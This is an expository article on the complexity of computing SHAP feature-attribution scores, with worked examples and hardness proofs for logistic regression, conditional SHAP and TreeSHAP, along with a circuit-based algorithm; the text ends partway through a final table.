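# Parameterized complexity and approximability of Shapley attribution and other explanation measures

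## Shapley scores and the ways a problem can be hard

Feature attribution means splitting a single output of a machine-learning model among the inputs that produced it. When a bank's model turns down a loan application, an attribution method assigns a number to the applicant's income, age and repayment history to represent each feature's share in the decision. A common way to choose these numbers comes from cooperative game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for dividing the proceeds of a joint venture among players who had contributed unequally. In 2017 Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee used that rule, with features as the players, to build a family of explanation methods called SHAP (Shapley additive explanations).

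The rule is short to write down but, for many models, very slow to compute. Complexity theorists have explained much of why, and two branches of their field help show what can be done about it. Parameterized complexity measures running time against a second number besides the size of the input, such as the width of a network. Approximation theory studies how close a fast algorithm can provably come to the right answer.

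### Coalitions and the formula

Let N = {1, …, n} be the set of features and x the input to be explained. A coalition S is a set of features held fixed at their values in x. A value function v assigns a number to each coalition. For the moment, let v(S) be the model's expected output when the features in S are fixed and the rest vary at random. Then v(N) is the model's actual output on x, and v(∅) is its average output. When feature i joins a coalition S, the value changes by v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S), the marginal contribution of i to S.

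A feature has as many marginal contributions as there are coalitions of the other features, 2^(n−1) of them, and they generally differ. The SHAP score of feature i is a weighted average of them all:

φ_i = Σ over S ⊆ N∖{i} of [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The factorials look arbitrary until one writes the same quantity the other way. Let the features join one at a time in some order π, and write P(i, π) for the set of features that come before i. Averaged over all n! orders,

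φ_i = (1/n!) · Σ over π of [ v(P(i, π) ∪ {i}) − v(P(i, π)) ]

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, give the counting argument that links the two. The features before i are exactly those in a coalition S in |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! orders, because the members of S can be arranged in |S|! ways and the features after i in (n − |S| − 1)! ways. Grouping the orders by the coalition that comes before i therefore produces the factorials.

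The second form also makes the efficiency property easy to see. Within one order, the marginal contributions add up to v(N) − v(∅), since every intermediate value is added once and subtracted once. This total is the same for every order, so averaging leaves it unchanged. For any model, the scores of all features therefore sum to the model's output on x minus its average output.

### A worked example

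In this example, a model has three binary features and outputs 1 when x1 AND (x2 OR x3) holds and 0 otherwise. The input is (1, 1, 1), which the model accepts, and each missing feature is an independent fair coin flip. The three features form eight coalitions, including the empty one.

| Coalition S | What remains random | v(S) |
|---|---|---|
| ∅ | everything | 1/2 · 3/4 = 3/8 |
| {1} | whether x2 or x3 is 1 | 3/4 |
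| {2} | whether x1 is 1 | 1/2 |
| {3} | whether x1 is 1 | 1/2 |
| {1, 2} | nothing that matters | 1 |
| {1, 3} | nothing that matters | 1 |
| {2, 3} | whether x1 is 1 | 1/2 |
| {1, 2, 3} | nothing | 1 |

With n = 3 the weights in the subset form are 1/3 for the empty coalition, 1/6 for each coalition of one feature and 1/3 for the coalition of two. For feature 1 the formula gives

φ_1 = 1/3 · (3/4 − 3/8) + 1/6 · (1 − 1/2) + 1/6 · (1 − 1/2) + 1/3 · (1 − 1/2) = 1/8 + 1/12 + 1/12 + 1/6 = 11/24

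and for feature 2

φ_2 = 1/3 · (1/2 − 3/8) + 1/6 · (1 − 3/4) + 1/6 · (1/2 − 1/2) + 1/3 · (1 − 1) = 1/24 + 1/24 = 1/12

Feature 3 is symmetric to feature 2, so φ_3 = 1/12 too. The permutation form gives the same values by averaging over the six orderings of the features.

| Order of joining | Contribution of 1 | of 2 | of 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 3/8 | 1/4 | 0 | 5/8 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 3/8 | 0 | 1/4 | 5/8 |
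| 2, 1, 3 | 1/2 | 1/8 | 0 | 5/8 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 1/2 | 1/8 | 0 | 5/8 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/8 | 5/8 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/8 | 5/8 |
| Average | 11/24 | 1/12 | 1/12 | 5/8 |

Every row sums to 5/8, and so do the scores, since 11/24 + 2/24 + 2/24 = 15/24 = 5/8. This is the output minus the average output, 1 − 3/8.

Scores can be negative. *On the Complexity of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a toy classifier that accepts a conference paper if it follows the guidelines and also either has a deep theoretical result or combines a new framework with nice applications. The classifier accepts a paper that has everything except the deep result. Again with fair coins, that paper's scores are 23/64 for following the guidelines, 15/64 each for the framework and the applications, and −9/64 for the missing result, which counts against acceptance.

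Shapley proved that this average is the only scoring rule that satisfies efficiency and three other conditions. Interchangeable features must get equal scores (symmetry), a feature whose marginal contributions are all zero must get zero (dummy), and the scores for a sum of two games must be the sums of the scores for each game (linearity). The proof writes any value function as a weighted sum of unanimity games, in which a coalition is worth 1 if it contains a certain team T and 0 if it does not. Symmetry, dummy and efficiency force an equal split within each team, and linearity then determines the scores for the whole sum. In the running example, v minus its starting value of 3/8 is 3/8 times the game of team {1}, plus 1/8 times each of the games of {2}, {3}, {1, 2} and {1, 3}, minus 1/8 times each of the games of {2, 3} and {1, 2, 3}. Feature 1 therefore gets 3/8 + 1/16 + 1/16 − 1/24 =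 11/24, as before.

### Three meanings of a missing feature

The theorem determines the scores for a given v but not v itself, and the phrase "the rest vary at random" allows more than one choice. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) separated the options that earlier work had conflated. Below, f is the model, D is a probability distribution over inputs, and (x_S; z_rest) is the input that takes its values from x inside S and from z outside it.

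- Baseline SHAP picks one reference input z and sets v(S) = f(x_S; z_rest). Missing features take the reference values.
- Interventional SHAP draws z from D and averages, v(S) = E[f(x_S; z_rest)]. The missing features come from D with no regard to the values fixed in S.
- Conditional SHAP averages the model over only those inputs that agree with x on S, v(S) = E[f(z) | z_S = x_S].

Baseline SHAP is interventional SHAP with a distribution that always returns the same reference input z. Efficiency holds for all three variants, but the total for baseline SHAP is f(x) − f(z).

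Shapley scores depend heavily on the baseline. In the running example, the baseline (0, 0, 0), where every feature is off, gives scores of 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. With the baseline (1, 0, 0), where x1 is already on, the scores become 0, 1/2 and 1/2. Feature 1 therefore moves from first to last, even though the model and the input are the same. Neither ranking is a mistake, because each set of scores explains the change in the model's output from a different baseline.

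Sundararajan and Najmi prove that interventional and conditional SHAP coincide when the features are independent under D. Conditioning on the values in S then does not change the distribution of the other features, so both versions draw them from the same distribution. The scores 11/24, 1/12 and 1/12 are therefore correct under both.

Interventional and conditional SHAP scores can differ when features are dependent. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) gives a minimal example, f(x1, x2) = x1 with correlated features. Suppose, for instance, that x1 is a fair coin flip, x2 is an exact copy of it, and the input to explain is (1, 1). Interventional SHAP gives x1 a score of 1/2 and x2 a score of 0, because the model never reads x2. Under conditional SHAP, fixing x2 = 1 implies that x1 = 1, so the coalition {2} has the same value as the coalition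 {1}, and each feature scores 1/4.

Sundararajan and Najmi regard this as a defect, and they also found it in practice. They fitted a sparse linear model to records of 442 diabetes patients with ten features each. Seven features got a coefficient of zero, but conditional SHAP, computed on the training data, still gave them non-zero scores. In a fairness audit, such a score could lead someone to think that a model uses a protected attribute when it does not. Defenders of the conditional variant reply that it measures the information a feature carries, which may be what the auditor wants, and that the interventional variant evaluates the model on inputs that cannot occur. In the copied-coin case, the interventional variant needs the model's output on (1, 0), which has probability zero. Neither side has the stronger case in general, because they are answering different questions about the model.

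The interventional definition draws the missing features from D together, so they keep their correlations with one another and lose only their link to S. Replacing D with a version in which every feature is independent gives a different definition. Sundararajan and Najmi show this with f = x1 · x2, where both features are 0 half the time and both are 1 the other half. The average output is 1/2 under D but 1/4 once the features are made independent, so the scores add up to different totals. Popular software mostly computes the interventional variant. Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values*, note this of KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP, two of the standard tools, and show that the choice of variant can determine whether a fast exact algorithm exists.

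### What it means for a score to be hard

The formula requires the values of 2^n coalitions, and each value may itself be an average over exponentially many inputs. Sarpong and Commey put the limit of direct evaluation at around 20 features, but for some models other methods are much faster. For a linear model f(x) = w1·x1 + … + wn·xn under the interventional variant, adding feature i to any coalition changes the expected output by w_i times the difference between x_i and its mean. All 2^(n−1) marginal contributions are therefore equal to the score, which takes one multiplication to compute. To call the scores hard for some kind of model, one has to show that no efficient algorithm exists for computing them.

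A problem is usually considered easy if some algorithm solves it in polynomial time, and hard otherwise. Polynomial time means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length. Here the input is a description of the model, the distribution and x. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that can be solved in polynomial time, though the term "polynomial time" also applies to problems whose answer is a number. NC is the class of problems within P that a polynomial number of processors working in parallel can solve in a number of steps polynomial in the logarithm of the input length.

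NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" answer has a short certificate that an efficient algorithm can check. One example is whether a Boolean formula accepts any input, where an accepting input is the certificate. In coNP, the "no" answers have such certificates. Whether a formula accepts every input is a coNP problem, because a single rejected input proves that the answer is "no". Nobody has proved that P and NP differ, but nearly everyone in the field believes they do, and hardness results about explanations assume this or something closely related.

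#P (read "sharp P") contains the counting versions of NP problems: how many certificates are there? The standard example is model counting, where the task is to count the inputs that a Boolean classifier accepts. The running example accepts three of its eight inputs, which is where the average output of 3/8 came from. Counting is at least as hard as deciding, because anyone who knows the count knows whether it is zero. It can be far harder. Consider formulas in disjunctive normal form (DNF), which are ORs of ANDs; the running example is one, once rewritten as (x1 AND x2) OR (x1 AND x3). To find out whether a DNF formula accepts anything, scan for an AND that does not contradict itself. Counting what it accepts is #P-hard. The trouble lies in the overlaps: each of the two ANDs above accepts two inputs, but both accept (1, 1, 1), so the total is three and not four, and in a formula with hundreds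 of ANDs the overlaps become unmanageable.

Terms like #P-hard are defined using reductions. Problem A reduces to problem B if some polynomial-time algorithm solves A using an oracle, a hypothetical subroutine that solves any instance of B in a single step. Replacing the oracle with a fast algorithm for B would give a fast algorithm for A, so if A is hard, B is too. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it, and #P-hard if every problem in #P does. Computing exact SHAP scores is #P-hard for many common kinds of model because model counting reduces to it.

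*On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues, 2021) defines the problem for a class of functions and a class of distributions. The algorithm receives any function from the first class and any distribution from the second, and it must always return the correct scores. A hardness result means that no polynomial-time algorithm can do this for every instance unless a widely held conjecture is false. It does not show that any particular model is hard, and no single model and input could be, since an algorithm might have the answer written into it. The instances used in the proof may be contrived, and a network trained on hospital records may not resemble them.

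If Shapley scores are hard to compute for a class of models, they are also hard for every class that contains it, while an efficient algorithm for a class also works for any smaller class within it. A hardness proof for very simple models is therefore more informative than one for all neural networks. Much of the work in this literature has tried to find the boundary between easy and hard classes by proving hardness for simpler models and finding algorithms for more general ones.

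### Measuring hardness against a parameter

Where they don't meet, it helps to know what the hard instances have in common. They may all be very wide networks, or ensembles of very many trees. Parameterized complexity makes this precise by giving each instance a number k, called the parameter, in addition to its size n. Here n is the size of the whole input, not just the number of features. *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (Marzouk, Bassan and Katz, 2025) describes the aim as confining the combinatorial explosion to k.

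A problem is fixed-parameter tractable (FPT) if some algorithm solves it in time g(k) · n^c, where c is a constant and g is any computable function. The running time may grow very quickly with k, but the exponent of n stays fixed. A problem is in XP if some algorithm solves it in time n^g(k). This is also polynomial in n for each fixed k, but it is a much weaker guarantee because the exponent can grow with k.

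When n = 1,000 and k = 10, an algorithm that takes 2^k · n² steps needs about 10^9 steps, while one that takes n^k steps needs 10^30. At a billion steps a second, the first takes about one second and the second about thirty trillion years. Doubling n multiplies the first running time by 4 and the second by 1,024.

Some problems in XP appear not to be in FPT. One is clique, the problem of deciding whether a network of n people contains k who all know each other. Trying every group of k takes roughly n^k steps, and decades of work have not produced an algorithm whose exponent of n doesn't depend on k. Clique is complete for W[1], the lowest in a series of classes W[1], W[2] and so on. Theorists define these classes using the problem of deciding whether a circuit of a certain shape accepts some input with exactly k ones. A problem is W[1]-hard if every problem in W[1] reduces to it by a reduction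 that runs in FPT time and keeps the new parameter bounded by a function of the old one. An FPT algorithm for any W[1]-hard problem would therefore yield one for clique, which hardly anyone expects to exist.

Worse still is a problem that stays NP-hard when k is a constant. Colouring the vertices of a graph with k colours so that no two neighbours match is NP-hard already at k = 3. Such a problem is para-NP-hard, and unless P = NP it has no XP algorithm either. Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Decisions in ML Models*, give the order of the classes, with P now standing for parameterized problems solvable in polynomial time outright:

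P ⊆ FPT ⊆ W[1] ⊆ W[2] ⊆ … ⊆ XP ∩ para-NP ⊆ para-NP

Researchers believe that all of these inclusions are strict. The two kinds of hardness differ in practice. If computing an explanation is W[1]-hard in the number of trees but still in XP, an ensemble of three trees may be manageable, whereas if it is para-NP-hard, the worst cases are already intractable at some fixed number of trees.

These classes consist of yes-or-no problems, but a SHAP score is a number. The time bounds for FPT and XP apply unchanged to computing a number. To express hardness, we can either ask whether a feature's score exceeds a threshold t, which is the decision version that Van den Broeck and colleagues define, or use the counting analogue and call a problem para-#P-hard if it remains #P-hard at some constant value of the parameter.

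An FPT algorithm can still be impractical, because the function g may be enormous. With 2^(2^k) in place of 2^k, the factor at k = 10 is about 10^308, and the XP algorithm above would be a much better choice. The parameter also has to be small on the models people actually use. If one parameter isn't enough, one can take several and treat their sum as the parameter, as Ordyniak and colleagues do. Adding a parameter can only make a problem easier, so an algorithm that requires four quantities to be small is a weaker result than one that requires only one of them to be small. For the same reason, a hardness result is stronger if it holds even with all four as parameters.

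### Measuring error

The other option is to approximate the score. Let φ be the true score and a the algorithm's answer. The answer has additive error at most ε if |a − φ| ≤ ε, measured in the units of the model's output. It has relative error at most ε if |a − φ| ≤ ε · |φ|, so the allowed error shrinks as |φ| shrinks.

Feature 2 of the running example has a true score of 1/12, or about 0.083. With ε = 0.1, a relative guarantee keeps the estimate between 0.075 and 0.092. An additive guarantee with the same ε allows any estimate from −0.017 to 0.183, so it could be zero, have the wrong sign, or be more than twice the true value.

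The gold standard for approximation is a fully polynomial-time randomized approximation scheme, or FPRAS. It takes any ε > 0 as part of its input, returns an answer with relative error at most ε with probability at least 3/4, and runs in time polynomial in the input size and 1/ε. The 3/4 is a convention, since taking the median of repeated runs pushes the probability as close to 1 as one likes. An FPRAS can exist even when exact computation is intractable. The standard example is again model counting for DNF formulas, which is #P-hard to do exactly but has an FPRAS, given by Richard Karp and colleagues in 1989. Hardness of computing SHAP scores exactly therefore doesn't settle whether they can be approximated.

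Proofs that no FPRAS exists need assumptions about randomized algorithms. BPP is the class of yes-or-no problems that a randomized polynomial-time algorithm answers correctly with probability at least 3/4 on every input. RP is the narrower class in which such an algorithm may err only by answering "no" when the correct answer is "yes". The usual assumption is that NP-hard problems lie outside both classes.

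For a classifier with outputs 0 and 1, every marginal contribution lies between −1 and 1, and so does every score, so a relative guarantee of ε is also an additive one. The converse fails because scores can be tiny. Suppose a model outputs 1 only when all of its 20 features are 1, and consider the all-zeros input, with features drawn as fair coins as before. The average output is 2^(−20), and it drops to zero once any feature is fixed to its input value. By efficiency and symmetry, each feature scores −2^(−20)/20, about −5 · 10^(−8). An estimate of 0 therefore has an additive error of only about 5 · 10^(−8) but a relative error of 100 per cent. To get a relative guarantee from an additive method here, ε would have to shrink exponentially with the number of features, and a running time polynomial in 1/ε would become exponential. An algorithm with a relative guarantee must also return exactly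 0 when the true score is 0, so it must be able to distinguish a very small score from zero.

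## Why exact scores are as hard as counting

The efficiency property links SHAP scores to model counting in a single line. Let M be a classifier with outputs 0 and 1 over n binary features, let e be the input to explain, and let every missing feature be an independent fair coin flip. Each input then has probability 2^(−n), so the average output v(∅) is the number of accepted inputs divided by 2^n. By efficiency, the scores sum to M(e) − v(∅). Rearranging gives the identity that Arenas and colleagues prove:

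number of accepted inputs = 2^n · ( M(e) − Σ φ_i )

In the running example, the scores sum to 5/8 and the output is 1, so the identity gives 8 · (1 − 5/8) = 3, the correct count. The choice of e does not matter. For example, the model rejects (0, 0, 0), so its scores sum to −3/8, and 8 · (0 + 3/8) is again 3.

With a fast algorithm for exact SHAP scores, we could count the inputs that M accepts by running M once on any input e, calling the algorithm once for each of the n features, and doing a little arithmetic. This requires only that M runs in polynomial time. Computing exact SHAP scores is therefore #P-hard for every class of such classifiers for which model counting is #P-hard. DNF formulas are one such class, even when every AND joins just two unnegated variables.

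This argument depends on the scores being exact. The count is a whole number, so rounding recovers it only if the error in the sum is below 2^(−n−1), which for 100 features means about 30 correct decimal places. The argument also uses independent features, so it applies to both interventional and conditional SHAP.

### Computing scores from expected values

The identity implies that computing scores is at least as hard as counting. Van den Broeck and colleagues proved that, when features are independent, it is also no harder than computing expected values. For any model f with numerical outputs and any individual feature probabilities, computing the SHAP scores of f and computing its expected output reduce to each other in polynomial time. Subtracting the sum of the scores from f(e) gives the expected output, E[f] = f(e) − Σ φ_i, but the reverse reduction is more involved.

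Suppose we have an oracle that takes a probability for each feature and returns the expected output of f. The features are binary, and we can relabel their values so that the input e is all ones. We want to compute the score of feature 0, one of n + 1 features. Let p_0 be the probability that feature 0 equals 1, and let f_1 and f_0 be the model with feature 0 set to 1 and 0, respectively. The oracle also returns the expected output of f_1 or f_0 if we give it a probability of 1 or 0 for feature 0.

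Before feature 0 joins a coalition S, the expected output is a mixture of f_1 and f_0 in proportions p_0 and 1 − p_0. Afterwards it is that of f_1 alone. The marginal contribution is therefore

(1 − p_0) · ( E[f_1 | S] − E[f_0 | S] )

where "| S" means that the features in S are fixed to 1. The Shapley weights depend only on the size of S, so the individual values are unnecessary. It is enough to know, for each size k, the total V_k of the expected outputs over all coalitions of that size, once for f_1 and once for f_0. That leaves 2(n + 1) numbers to find. Each is still a very long sum, since with n = 100 the total V_50 has about 10^29 terms.

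The oracle can add up those terms if it receives different probabilities. Choose a number z > 0 and change every p_j to (p_j + z)/(1 + z). This amounts to tossing a biased coin for each feature: with probability z/(1 + z) the coin pins the feature to 1, and otherwise the feature varies as before. The pinned features form a random coalition, and any particular coalition of size k comes up with probability z^k/(1 + z)^n. The oracle's answer E_z is thus an average over all 2^n coalitions, and multiplying by (1 + z)^n gives

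(1 + z)^n · E_z = V_0 + V_1 · z + V_2 · z² + … + V_n · z^n

The right-hand side is a polynomial of degree n in z whose coefficients are the unknown totals. Its values at n + 1 different points determine it, so n + 1 queries are enough. Interpolation recovers the coefficients from those values by solving n + 1 linear equations, which takes on the order of n³ steps.

For feature 1 of the running example, f_1 is x2 OR x3 and f_0 is always 0. Two other features remain, so three queries suffice.

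| z | Changed probability of x2 and x3 | E_z | (1 + z)² · E_z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3/4 | 15/16 | 15/4 |
| 2 | 5/6 | 35/36 | 35/4 |
| 3 | 7/8 | 63/64 | 63/4 |

The only quadratic through these three points is 3/4 + 2z + z², so V_0 = 3/4, V_1 = 2 and V_2 = 1. These values are correct because x2 OR x3 holds with probability 3/4 when nothing is fixed and with probability 1 once either feature is fixed. The weights are 1/3, 1/6 and 1/3, and 1 − p_0 is 1/2, so the score is 1/2 · (1/4 + 1/3 + 1/3) = 11/24, as before.

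Features with more than two values need an extra step, which merges all values other than the one in e into a single alternative. Apart from fixing feature 0, the procedure changes only the probabilities, not the model, so the equivalence holds for each function separately, however small the class. It requires an oracle that accepts arbitrary probabilities, and one that handles only uniform probabilities would not be enough.

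### Two separate costs

The 2^n coalitions in the SHAP formula don't by themselves make exact scores hard to compute, though people often cite them to explain why SHAP is slow. Evaluating the sum term by term takes exponential time, but there may be a shortcut. A linear model has just as many coalitions as any other model, yet each of its scores takes one multiplication. Decision trees and certain circuits also have polynomial-time algorithms, because their expected outputs are easy to compute.

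Another source of difficulty is computing v(S) itself. When features are independent, this is the difficulty that matters, because by the equivalence, scores are easy to compute exactly when expected outputs are. Without independence, or with a single reference input in place of a distribution, the equivalence no longer applies, and the weighted sum can be hard to compute even when each v(S) is easy. The table lists one easy case and four hard ones.

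| Model and distribution | SHAP variant | Value of one coalition | Exact scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model, independent features | interventional and conditional | easy | easy |
| Logistic regression, independent features | interventional and conditional | #P-hard | #P-hard |
| Model that returns one feature, naive Bayes distribution | conditional | easy | NP-hard |
| Model that returns one feature, rows of a dataset | conditional | one pass over the data | #P-hard |
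| OR of two-variable ANDs, one reference input | baseline | one run of the model | #P-hard |

### Logistic regression

A logistic regression model computes a weighted sum of its features, w0 + w1·x1 + … + wn·xn, and turns it into a probability with the function σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). Logistic regression is one of the simplest models in common use, but Van den Broeck and colleagues prove that computing its expected output is #P-hard even when every feature is a fair coin flip.

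The proof reduces from number partitioning. Given whole numbers k_1, …, k_n that add up to 2c, it is #P-hard to count the subsets whose sum is exactly c. To count them with logistic regression, the proof takes a large number m and sets w_i = m · k_i and w0 = −m·c − m/2. Each input then selects a subset of the numbers, and the weighted sum is m · (s − c) − m/2, where s is the subset's sum.

Now pair each subset with its complement. If the subset sums to c, so does the complement. Both weighted sums are then −m/2, and both outputs are almost 0. Otherwise one side exceeds c by at least 1 and has an output of almost 1, while the other falls short and has an output of almost 0. Each unbalanced pair therefore adds about 1 to the total output and each balanced pair adds about 0. If B is the number of balanced subsets, then

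B ≈ 2^n − 2^(n+1) · E[f]

For the numbers 1, 2 and 3 with c = 3, the balanced subsets are {3} and {1, 2}. The three subsets with larger sums have outputs near 1 and the other five have outputs near 0, so E[f] is about 3/8, and the formula gives 8 − 16 · 3/8 = 2. If m grows in proportion to n, the errors stay small enough for rounding to give the exact count.

By the equivalence, SHAP scores are also #P-hard to compute for logistic regression, and therefore for neural networks with sigmoid activations, since a single sigmoid neuron is a logistic regression model. This hardness applies to scores for the model's output probability. Scores for the log-odds, the weighted sum inside σ, are easy to compute because that sum is linear.

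The proof also depends on weights with many digits. If the weights are small whole numbers, the weighted sum can take only a modest number of values. Dynamic programming can then compute the probability of each value by adding one feature at a time, and these probabilities give the expected output to any desired precision.

### When features depend on one another

Marzouk and colleagues point out that most of the early complexity results concern conditional SHAP. When features are dependent, conditional SHAP can be hard to compute even for a nearly trivial model.

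The naive Bayes distribution is about the simplest distribution with dependent features. One feature, x_0, is the parent of all the others, which are independent of each other once x_0 is known. For example, x_0 might record whether a patient has a disease, and the others might record symptoms. Van den Broeck and colleagues consider the model f(x) = x_0, which returns the disease feature. Its interventional SHAP scores are easy to compute. If e has x_0 = 1, that feature scores 1 − p_0 and every other feature scores 0. But under conditional SHAP, deciding whether the score of x_0 exceeds a given threshold is NP-hard.

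For a coalition S of symptoms, v(S) is the probability that x_0 = 1 given those symptoms. By Bayes' rule, each symptom in S adds a fixed amount to the log-odds of x_0, so v(S) is a logistic function of a sum over S. With suitable probabilities, symptom i adds m · k_i, and v(S) is the same function as in the logistic regression proof. Adding x_0 to S makes the value 1, so the score of x_0 is 1 minus a weighted average of v(S) over all coalitions of symptoms. A coalition and its complement have equal Shapley weights, so the pairing argument still works. The average is about 1/2 if there is no balanced subset and lower if there is one, so a balanced subset raises the score of x_0.

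Computing any one v(S) here takes a few multiplications. The hardness comes entirely from adding them up, and choosing a simpler model cannot remove it, because the model here returns a single feature and hardly any model is simpler. The problem is also hard for every class of distributions that includes naive Bayes, such as Bayesian networks of bounded treewidth. However, the scores in the proof's two cases can be very close. With 20 numbers, a pair of balanced subsets of ten numbers each raises the score by only about 2.6 · 10^(−7), so the result does not apply to rough estimates.

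In practice, people often use the empirical distribution, which gives each of the m rows of training data probability 1/m. For conditional SHAP, v(S) is then the model's average output over the rows that match e on S, and computing it takes one pass over the data. Even so, Van den Broeck and colleagues prove that computing the exact scores is #P-hard, again for models that return a single feature.

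The construction uses a data table of zeros and ones whose first row is all ones, and e is also all ones. The model returns the value of a special column, which is 1 in the first row and 0 elsewhere. For any set S of ordinary columns, let g(S) be the number of rows with ones everywhere in S. Only the first row contributes to the average, so v(S) = 1/g(S). The score of the special column combines the values 1/g(S) over all sets S. One can pad the table with extra rows and columns, compute the score each time, and interpolate, much as before, to find how many sets of each size have each value of g.

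Those numbers are enough to solve a known counting problem. Each row i gets a Boolean variable U_i, each column j gets a variable V_j, and each zero in row i and column j adds the requirement that U_i OR V_j holds. If S is the set of columns whose variables are false, the rows whose variables are false can be any subset of the g(S) matching rows, those with ones throughout S, which gives 2^g(S) choices. The number of satisfying assignments is therefore the sum of 2^g(S) over all S. For a table with rows (1, 1) and (1, 0), the sets ∅, {1}, {2} and {1, 2} have 2, 2, 1 and 1 matching rows, so the sum is 4 + 4 + 2 + 2 = 12. This agrees with a direct count, since the table's only zero requires U_2 OR V_2, which holds for 12 of the 16 assignments. Scott Provan and Michael Ball proved in 1983 that counting the satisfying assignments of such formulas is #P-hard.

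### What this meant for tree algorithms

The result for datasets contradicted a claim about TreeSHAP, a popular tool that Lundberg and colleagues proposed in 2018 for decision trees and tree ensembles. They claimed that it computed exact SHAP scores in polynomial time, with v(S) defined as a conditional expectation. To find v(S), the algorithm moves down the tree from the root. At a split on a feature in S, it follows the branch that e takes. At any other split, it averages the values from the two branches, weighted by how many training rows went each way.

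People had already questioned this in online discussions, and Van den Broeck and colleagues give a small counterexample. Their dataset has six rows and two binary features, x1 and x2. The rows (0, 0) and (1, 1) occur twice each, and (0, 1) and (1, 0) occur once each. The tree splits first on x1 and then on x2. When x2 is fixed at 0, three rows match, two with x1 = 0 and one with x1 = 1, so the conditional expectation is 2/3 · f(0, 0) + 1/3 · f(1, 0). But the algorithm reaches the split on x1 first, where the six rows divide evenly, so it gives each value a weight of 1/2. For a tree that computes the same function but splits on x2 first, the algorithm returns the correct weights from the same data.

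No repair can make the algorithm both exact and fast in general. A tree at most about twice the size of a dataset can represent the dataset's distribution, using one leaf per distinct row to store that row's frequency. Computing exact conditional SHAP is therefore also #P-hard when the distribution is given by a tree.

These hardness results do not make interventional scores for trees hard to compute. Marzouk and colleagues show that, under empirical distributions, the interventional and baseline scores of a single decision tree take polynomial time to compute, while the conditional scores are NP-hard.

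### A single reference input

Baseline SHAP scores can be as hard to compute as counting, even though v(S) involves no expectation and takes only one run of the model to evaluate. The counting identity doesn't help prove this, because the scores add up to f(e) − f(z), where z is the reference input, and two runs of the model give that number.

In *From Shapley Value to Model Counting and Back*, Kara, Olteanu and Suciu (2023) study Shapley values for Boolean functions, where a coalition's value is the function's output when its members are set to 1 and all other variables to 0. In this report's terms, this is baseline SHAP with an all-ones input and an all-zeros reference. They prove that computing these scores and counting accepted inputs reduce to each other in polynomial time for every class of functions closed under replacing a variable with an OR of new variables.

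Those replacements serve the same purpose as the changed probabilities did earlier. An OR of ℓ new variables is true in 2^ℓ − 1 ways and false in one. If every variable is replaced by such an OR, an accepted input with k ones becomes (2^ℓ − 1)^k accepted inputs. Counting the accepted inputs of the enlarged function for n + 1 values of ℓ gives n + 1 points on a polynomial, and interpolation recovers how many accepted inputs of the original function have each number of ones. Doing this for the function and for versions of it with one variable set to 0 yields the scores. Kara and colleagues use the same kind of replacement to compute counts from scores.

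Baseline scores are #P-hard to compute for formulas that are ORs of terms x_i AND y_j, where the x and y variables form two separate groups. Counting the accepted inputs of these formulas is #P-hard, and replacing a variable with an OR and multiplying out gives another formula of the same kind, so counting reduces to computing the scores. Finding the value of any one coalition takes a single run of the formula. The hardness here therefore comes from the sum over coalitions, although proving this required the reduction from counting.

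## Models whose exact scores can be computed quickly

When features are independent, a model's exact SHAP scores can be computed efficiently if and only if its expected output can. The reduction from SHAP scores to expected outputs calls an expectation oracle many times and interpolates from the results. For a large class of Boolean classifiers, Arenas and colleagues give a more direct algorithm that goes through the classifier's circuit once, from inputs to output.

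### One pass through a circuit

A Boolean circuit computes the classifier's output from its features with AND, OR and NOT gates. It is deterministic if two inputs of the same OR gate can never both be true. It is decomposable if the inputs of each AND gate share no features. The running example, x1 AND (x2 OR x3), is decomposable but not deterministic, because x2 and x3 can both be 1. Writing the OR as x2 OR (NOT x2 AND x3) makes the circuit deterministic without changing the function.

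Shapley weights depend only on the size of a coalition, so the algorithm groups coalitions by size. For a gate that depends on m features, it stores one number a_k for each k from 0 to m. The number a_k is the probability that the gate outputs 1 once we fix a coalition of k of those features, summed over all such coalitions. Each gate therefore needs m + 1 numbers instead of 2^m. When each gate has two inputs, the algorithm computes these numbers using the following rules.

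- A gate that reads feature j has the list (p_j, e_j), where p_j is the probability that the feature equals 1 and e_j is its value in the input being explained.
- A NOT gate replaces each a_k with C(m, k) − a_k, because there are C(m, k) coalitions of size k and each probability q becomes 1 − q.
- An OR gate adds its two input lists size by size. At most one input can be true, so the probabilities add.
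- An AND gate convolves its two input lists a and b: the new number for size k is the sum of a_i · b_(k−i) over all i. A coalition of size k has i features on one side and k − i on the other, and the two sides are independent, so their probabilities multiply.

The algorithm can add two lists at an OR gate only if they cover the same features. If one input lacks r features that the other has, the algorithm first convolves that input's list with C(r, 0), …, C(r, r), since those r features can join a coalition without affecting that input.

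To score feature i, we make the pass once with the feature set to 1 and once with it set to 0. If the output lists are γ and δ, then

φ_i = (e_i − p_i) · Σ over k from 0 to n − 1 of [ k! · (n − k − 1)! / n! ] · (γ_k − δ_k)

The factor e_i − p_i corresponds to the 1 − p_0 in the earlier reduction, where the feature's value in the explained input was always 1.

For feature 1 of the running example, with input (1, 1, 1) and fair coins, the lists are:

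| Gate | Size 0 | Size 1 | Size 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x2 | 1/2 | 1 | |
| x3 | 1/2 | 1 | |
| NOT x2 | 1/2 | 0 | |
| NOT x2 AND x3 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 0 |
| x2, extended to cover x3 | 1/2 | 3/2 | 1 |
| x2 OR (NOT x2 AND x3) | 3/4 | 2 | 1 |
| Output with x1 = 1 | 3/4 | 2 | 1 |
| Output with x1 = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

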